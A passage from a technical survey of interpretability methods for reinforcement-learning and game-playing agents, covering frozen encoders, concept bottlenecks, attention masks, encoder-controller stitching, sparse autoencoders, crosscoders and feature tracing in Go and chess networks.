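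The layer after this encoder turns 3,136 activations into 64. In Pong, agents with random encoders used only 1 to 3 of these 64 neurons, or 5 to 11 if the game sometimes randomly repeated their previous action. Agents with trained encoders used 55 to 64. Agents with random encoders used more neurons in more complex games, with 19 to 26 in Breakout and about 42 in Space Invaders.

The random filters had not been trained to detect the ball or the paddles, so this dense layer presumably had to detect them. Some of the same few neurons also distinguish between actions. Freezing the encoder therefore kept conceptual processing out of the convolutional layers, but it moved part of the sensory processing into the layers that handle conceptual processing.

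### Separate networks for policy and value

Many designs use separate networks for the policy and the value. Each network then learns only what its own output needs, which can keep some shortcuts out of the policy. For example, the CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels used irrelevant background objects to estimate how much of a level remained. The estimate helps predict reward on those levels but doesn't help choose a move, so a separate policy network would be less likely to learn this shortcut.

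Using separate networks for the policy and the value doesn't necessarily produce more units that reflect either one. Suhaimi and colleagues found that both kinds of unit were most plentiful in deep networks with a shared torso. Separate networks also have to process the image twice, and each still combines sensory and conceptual processing.

Separating the policy and value networks also removes one way to study the agent's behaviour. Hilton and colleagues could learn about their CoinRun agent's behaviour from its value estimate because the policy used the same activations. With separate networks, attributing the value estimate to activations would explain only the value network, which doesn't choose the moves.

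### Passing on only named facts

A stricter design, called a concept bottleneck, lets only named facts reach the controller. In Pong, the encoder might output six numbers: the vertical position of each paddle, and the ball's position and velocity along each axis. Anyone can check these numbers against the screen, or edit one and see how the agent's move changes.

The boundary is exact if the encoder learns only from labelled examples of these facts. If it is also trained on reward, its outputs may encode more than the facts they are named after. For instance, the encoder could give the ball's height as 40.01 instead of 40.00 whenever the agent is in danger, and the controller could learn to use the difference.

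How much a bottleneck lowers performance depends on what its list leaves out. A Breakout agent that received only the positions of the ball and the paddle would have no direct way to tell whether it had dug a tunnel through the bricks. The last hidden layer of the network that Zahavy and colleagues studied was organised around that distinction. A complete list may not lower performance at all. Chess and Go networks effectively have such a list, because their input gives the exact position of every piece, and they play extremely well. But their late layers still hold piece positions alongside judgements, so a clean boundary at the input doesn't keep sensory facts out of the layers after it.

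### An attention mask before the usual layers

In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Pham and Cangelosi let the network learn which parts of the image matter and display them as a mask, instead of naming objects in advance. Ordinary convolutional layers make such masks inaccurate because neighboring filter positions overlap. For example, a filter 8 pixels wide that moves across an 84-pixel image in steps of 4 has 20 positions. An object at pixel 6 is in both the first window (pixels 0 to 7) and the second (4 to 11), so it can activate two positions. Stretching the 20 positions back over the image also places them 4.2 pixels apart instead of 4, so the mask drifts away from the objects.

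In the design by Pham and Cangelosi, the first filters don't overlap. One layer uses 3-by-3 filters in steps of 3 and the next uses 2-by-2 filters in steps of 2. This shrinks the image from 84 by 84 to 14 by 14 positions, each covering its own patch of 6 by 6 pixels. Two small dense layers then give the activations z_i at each position a score e_i, and the network computes

α_i = exp(e_i) / Σ exp(e_k), masked z_i = α_i · z_i.

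The weights α_i form the mask. They add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Ordinary overlapping convolutions process the masked activations, and the whole network learns from reward.

Pham and Cangelosi tested the design on 57 Atari games after 50 million frames of training. Scores are percentages, with random play at 0 and a human player at 100. The published table labels the larger figures as medians and the smaller ones as means, but the labels are probably swapped, since a few games with very high scores usually pull the mean far above the median.

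| Network | Mean (probably) | Median (probably) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 922% | 140% |
| Overlapping filters with a mask | 955% | 146% |
| Non-overlapping filters with a mask, no ordinary convolutions after it | 896% | 134% |
| Full design | 944% | 157% |

The full design performs at least as well as the standard network, and leaving out the ordinary convolutions lowers both scores. Small differences are weak evidence, partly because Pham and Cangelosi had to repeat the training on games such as Tennis, where the agent could get stuck doing nothing.

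The mask doesn't separate sensing from judging. Which parts of the image matter depends on the rules of the game, so judging has already begun when the network computes the mask. Sensing also continues afterwards, because later layers have to assemble any object larger than 6 by 6 pixels. The mask shows which positions the network weights heavily, but a single weight per position can't show what is there or why it matters. Pham and Cangelosi judged the masks' clarity by looking at them, and they note that there is no standard test of interpretability.

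### Joining one agent's encoder to another's controller

Researchers can also look for a boundary in agents trained end to end on reward. In a stitching experiment, they cut two agents at the same layer and join the encoder of one to the controller of the other. If the combined agent plays well, the controller must be getting the information it needs from the other agent's encoder.

In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) tried this in CarRacing, a driving game seen from above. They trained agents with PPO on different grass colours and different tasks, such as driving slowly, and cut each network after the last convolutional layer. Directly joining the first half of one agent to the second half of another failed, even when both had learned the same task with the same grass, because agents that start from different random weights encode the same picture in different numbers.

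Their remedy is to describe each image by how similar it is to a fixed set of reference images, called anchors. If φ is the encoder and x its output for the current image, the controller receives

z = [sim(x, φ(a₁)), …, sim(x, φ(a_d))],

where a₁ to a_d are the anchors and sim is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. If one encoder's outputs are a rotated copy of another's, all these angles are the same and so is z. The anchors have to show the same moments of the game to both encoders, each in its own colours. Researchers can obtain them by replaying the same actions with different grass or by recolouring the images.

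This method, R3L, requires controllers trained on z from the start. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method, SAPS, which uses the anchors to estimate a map τ(x) = Rx + b from one encoder's outputs to the other's. SAPS works on ordinary agents without further training. The table gives average scores for an encoder trained on green grass and joined to various controllers.

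| Controller trained for | Its original agent | Joined directly | R3L | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green grass, different random start | 829 | 175 | 781 | 822 |
| Red grass | 854 | 167 | 787 | 786 |
| Blue grass | 852 | −4 | 794 | 829 |
| Slow driving | 996 | 148 | 268 | 764 |
| Rearranged controls | 879 | 106 | 781 | 846 |

With SAPS, most combined agents drive nearly as well as the original ones. The network can therefore be usefully divided after the convolutional layers, whose output contains everything the controller needs in a form that a simple map can translate between agents. The main exception is the slow task, where SAPS scores varied widely. R3L agents were already worse at this task before any stitching, scoring 624.

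A boundary between encoder and controller can be usable even if sensing doesn't end there. The simulated car described earlier, for instance, doesn't detect a pedestrian until its second layer. If we split the networks of two such cars after the first layer, either controller could still work with either encoder. Stitching could also succeed after the second layer, which already computes the judgement "must stop". It requires only that both agents divide the work between layers in the same way.

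Changing the task is a somewhat better test of whether the encoder contains judgements, because a controller for a new task might not be able to use judgements made for the old one. But all the CarRacing tasks involve following the same kind of road. Ricciardi and colleagues also cut the agents at only one layer, which they chose mainly because of how R3L combines successive frames. If stitching worked equally well at every layer, the end of the convolutional layers would not be special.

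Failure is also hard to interpret. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the original agents scored about 200, while SAPS combinations scored only 8 to 52, even with gravity unchanged. With a controller trained for weaker gravity, scores fell below −200. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that a small error in the map is enough to cause a crash. If so, the boundary could be as good as in CarRacing.

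### Robots with pre-trained vision

Vision-language-action models, which control robots, join pre-trained vision to a policy on a much larger scale. Developers start with a model that has learned from images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot movements rather than to maximize reward. The model expresses each movement with action tokens, a small set of rarely used tokens that developers have repurposed.

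Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for a boundary between understanding the task and controlling the robot in two such models, OpenVLA and π₀. They wrote the feed-forward step of each layer as

FFN(x) = Σ f_i(x) · w_i,

where the vectors w_i are fixed and the input x determines how much of each one the layer adds. They then used the model's output head to find the tokens that each vector favours, much as the logit lens does for activations. Action tokens were most common in the last layer but made up at least a few percent of the favoured tokens in every layer. Häon and colleagues conclude that the models have no hard transition from task to control.

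Their steering experiment points to more specialisation than this. They picked vectors associated with the word "up" in OpenVLA and fixed their activations at a chosen value. This moved the robot's gripper by an average of 0.007 when done in the early layers, 0.086 in the late layers and 0.098 in all layers. The early vectors may favour action tokens without having much effect on movement, or the output head may give a misleading reading of them because later layers would normally transform what they add.

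A layer in such a model may also do different work at different positions. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that each layer produces separate activations for every image patch, every word of the instruction and every part of the coming action. The same layer could process the picture at some positions while choosing a movement at others. Averaging its activations over all positions would hide this difference.

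### Following channels through a Go network

When a function spans many layers, a channel can be easier to follow than a layer. Haoxing Du showed this in a 2023 study of Leela Zero, a Go network with 40 residual blocks. Each block has 256 channels, and each channel holds one value for each of the board's 361 points. As in AlphaZero, residual connections carry these values forward unless a block changes them. Du found that most channels keep their meaning for many blocks, and some, such as those that record the positions of the stones, keep it through the whole network. Blocks can also clear a channel and reuse it for something else. They clear it by adding large negative numbers, because the network replaces negative sums with zero.

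Du worked backwards from the weights of the policy head and found that channel 166 carries information about the best moves. After the first block, the channel is active only on empty points and is already related to the final policy, and later blocks gradually bring it closer to that policy. Channel 24 holds a similar map shifted down one row, which leaves the top edge of the board free for information about passing. Du predicted from the weights that rotating a particular position would change how likely the network was to pass, although rotation makes no difference in Go. The network was two to three times as likely to pass in one of the four rotations as in the others.

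Du also looked for the components the network uses to judge ladders. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture a group on every move, and the defender can only extend it in a staircase towards the edge, where the attacker captures it. The ladder fails if one of the defender's stones, called a breaker, already stands in its path. In 50 pairs of generated positions, the network typically gave the ladder move a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

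To find where this difference arises, Du patched activations from the board with a breaker into the run without one. With log P as the log probability of the ladder move, the effect of a patch is

(log P_patched − log P_without) / (log P_with − log P_without).

An effect of 100% means that the patch accounts for the whole difference. Patching channel 118 in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%, enough to lower the typical probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important of the 256 channels had an effect of 15.7%.

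The network also detects the breaker about as early as it can. Information travels at most two points per block, so in one of Du's examples it needs at least four blocks to get from the breaker to the ladder move. By the fifth block, channel 118 differed sharply between the two boards.

Channel 118 hardly changed when Du moved a stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder. The channel may therefore detect only that a stone lies in a certain direction, which is closer to sensory information than to a judgement about the ladder. Later blocks must combine this information with whatever detects the ladder itself, and Du found that this later processing involves much of the network.

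The processing before channel 118 is spread out too. Du identified 154 combinations of block and channel that help form its signal, but together they reproduced only about 40% of its effect. The channel also covers only ladders that run in one direction, and other channels appear to do the same job for the rest. Following a single behaviour made the search manageable, but it gave no overview of what else these channels do.

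### Sparse autoencoders on agents

The path channels in the Sokoban agent also kept their functions across steps, but not every feature has its own channel. Sparse autoencoders can find features that are combinations of activations, usually in one layer at a time. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie trained one on the last hidden layer of a DQN that plays Ms. Pac-Man. The autoencoder represents the layer's 512 activations using 2,048 candidate features, at most 50 of which can be active at once.

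Feature 55 activates when the player is moving left along the bottom of the screen. It favours continuing left or turning up over turning back. Because it responds to sensory information and also influences the choice of action, even a single feature in this layer doesn't fit neatly into one function.

About 80% of the candidate features never activated in 1,000 test games. The remaining 400 or so are fewer than the number of activations in the layer. The small network may not have needed more features, or the autoencoder may have trained poorly.

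An autoencoder's training objective can also affect which features appear. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies agents that play the Game of Hidden Rules, in which the player has to work out the rule for sorting objects into buckets. Its autoencoder is trained to predict the agent's preferences among actions as well as to reconstruct the activations. This helps to keep the features that matter for behaviour, but it also favours features related to action. The share of features related to action would therefore be a poor estimate of how much of the layer serves action selection.

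### Features that span several layers

A separate autoencoder for each layer may list the same feature many times, and researchers then have to match the copies. Anthropic researchers introduced two methods for language models that avoid this. A crosscoder learns one list of features for several layers together:

1. Researchers run the network on many inputs and record the activations a_l of every layer l.
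2. The crosscoder combines them into a single list of features, f = max(0, Σ E_l · a_l + b), where E_l is a matrix of weights for layer l.
3. It reconstructs every layer from that same list, â_l = D_l · f + c_l.
4. Training reduces the reconstruction errors together with a penalty on active features, Σ_l ‖a_l − â_l‖² + λ Σ_i f_i · Σ_l ‖d_il‖.

Here d_il is the direction that feature i adds to layer l, and its length shows how strongly the feature appears there. Suppose the directions for an attacked-queen feature have lengths of 0, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.1 in layers 1 to 4. The feature is then mainly present in layers 2 and 3, and researchers can study it as one feature. But a crosscoder can't distinguish a layer that recomputes a feature from one whose residual connection carries it forward.

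Cross-layer transcoders address this problem by predicting what the feed-forward step of each layer adds, instead of everything the layer contains. If x_k is the input to this step in layer k, the transcoder computes features z_k from x_k and predicts the output of the step in layer l as

ŷ_l = Σ_(k≤l) D_(k→l) · z_k.

A feature read in layer 3 can thus contribute to the predictions for layers 3, 4, 5 and beyond. If three layers each strengthen the same signal, one feature can represent all three steps. A signal that only travels along the residual connection needs no feature in the later layers, because their feed-forward steps don't add it.

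However, the transcoder may use different steps from the network. If layer 5 computes its output from a result in layer 4, the transcoder might predict that output directly from a feature in layer 3 and omit the step in between. It also doesn't explain attention, and its predictions contain errors.

Researchers have begun to use cross-layer transcoders on chess networks. *Chessformer* (2026) introduces a transformer design for chess that works both as an engine, within Leela Chess Zero, and as a predictor of human moves. According to Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, *Chessformer* used cross-layer transcoders to find features for forks, pins and lesser-known patterns. Researchers do not seem to have applied crosscoders to game-playing agents yet.

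### Tracing a move through Leela

Lin and colleagues used a simpler combination on Leela Chess Zero: a separate transcoder for the feed-forward step of each layer, and a sparse replacement for each layer's attention. An attention feature collects a single number for each square i,

z_i = Σ_j A_ij · (w · x_j),

where x_j is the list of activations for square j, w picks out one kind of information, and A_ij sets how much of it moves from j to i. Unlike the cross-layer version, this method doesn't merge features from different layers, so researchers have to find the connections between them.

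Lin and colleagues removed each active feature in Leela and measured the change in the probability of a chosen move. They then selected the most influential features, removed each in turn, and measured how the later ones changed. The result is a network of connected features for one move, which they call a reasoning pathway. For the two most probable moves in a position, the 100 most influential features overlapped by only about 7% on average. Leela thus seems to evaluate different moves largely with different features in the same layers.

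Sensory and conceptual features appear together from the first layer. One feature in layer 0 detects opposing knights, and another marks squares that an opposing rook defends along its row. A feature in layer 1 responds to threats of checkmate by the opposing queen, though its activations matched that description only 67% of the time.

In one position, White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. Leela gives this move only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives to a pawn capture. The checkmate works because a bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry this information from d3 to h7. Studying only one of these layers would miss most of the mechanism.

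Blocking this transfer in all three features lowered the probability of checkmate only from 28.8% to 23.4%, so other features probably carry the information too. Subtracting double each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the function is distributed across layers. But subtracting double the contribution reverses the signal instead of removing it, so the result may exaggerate how much Leela normally relies on these three features.

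They also found a possible reason why Leela underrates the checkmate. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has no direct part in the attack, raised the probability of checkmate to 91.7%. Ablating the layer-0 feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect. The ablation also weakened a layer-10 feature that is related to queen exchanges and depends on whether the queen is protected. Lin and colleagues conclude that Leela gives too much weight to defence in this position. If they are right, the pawn's location is sensory information from the first layer, but its influence on the move comes from how later layers evaluate it.
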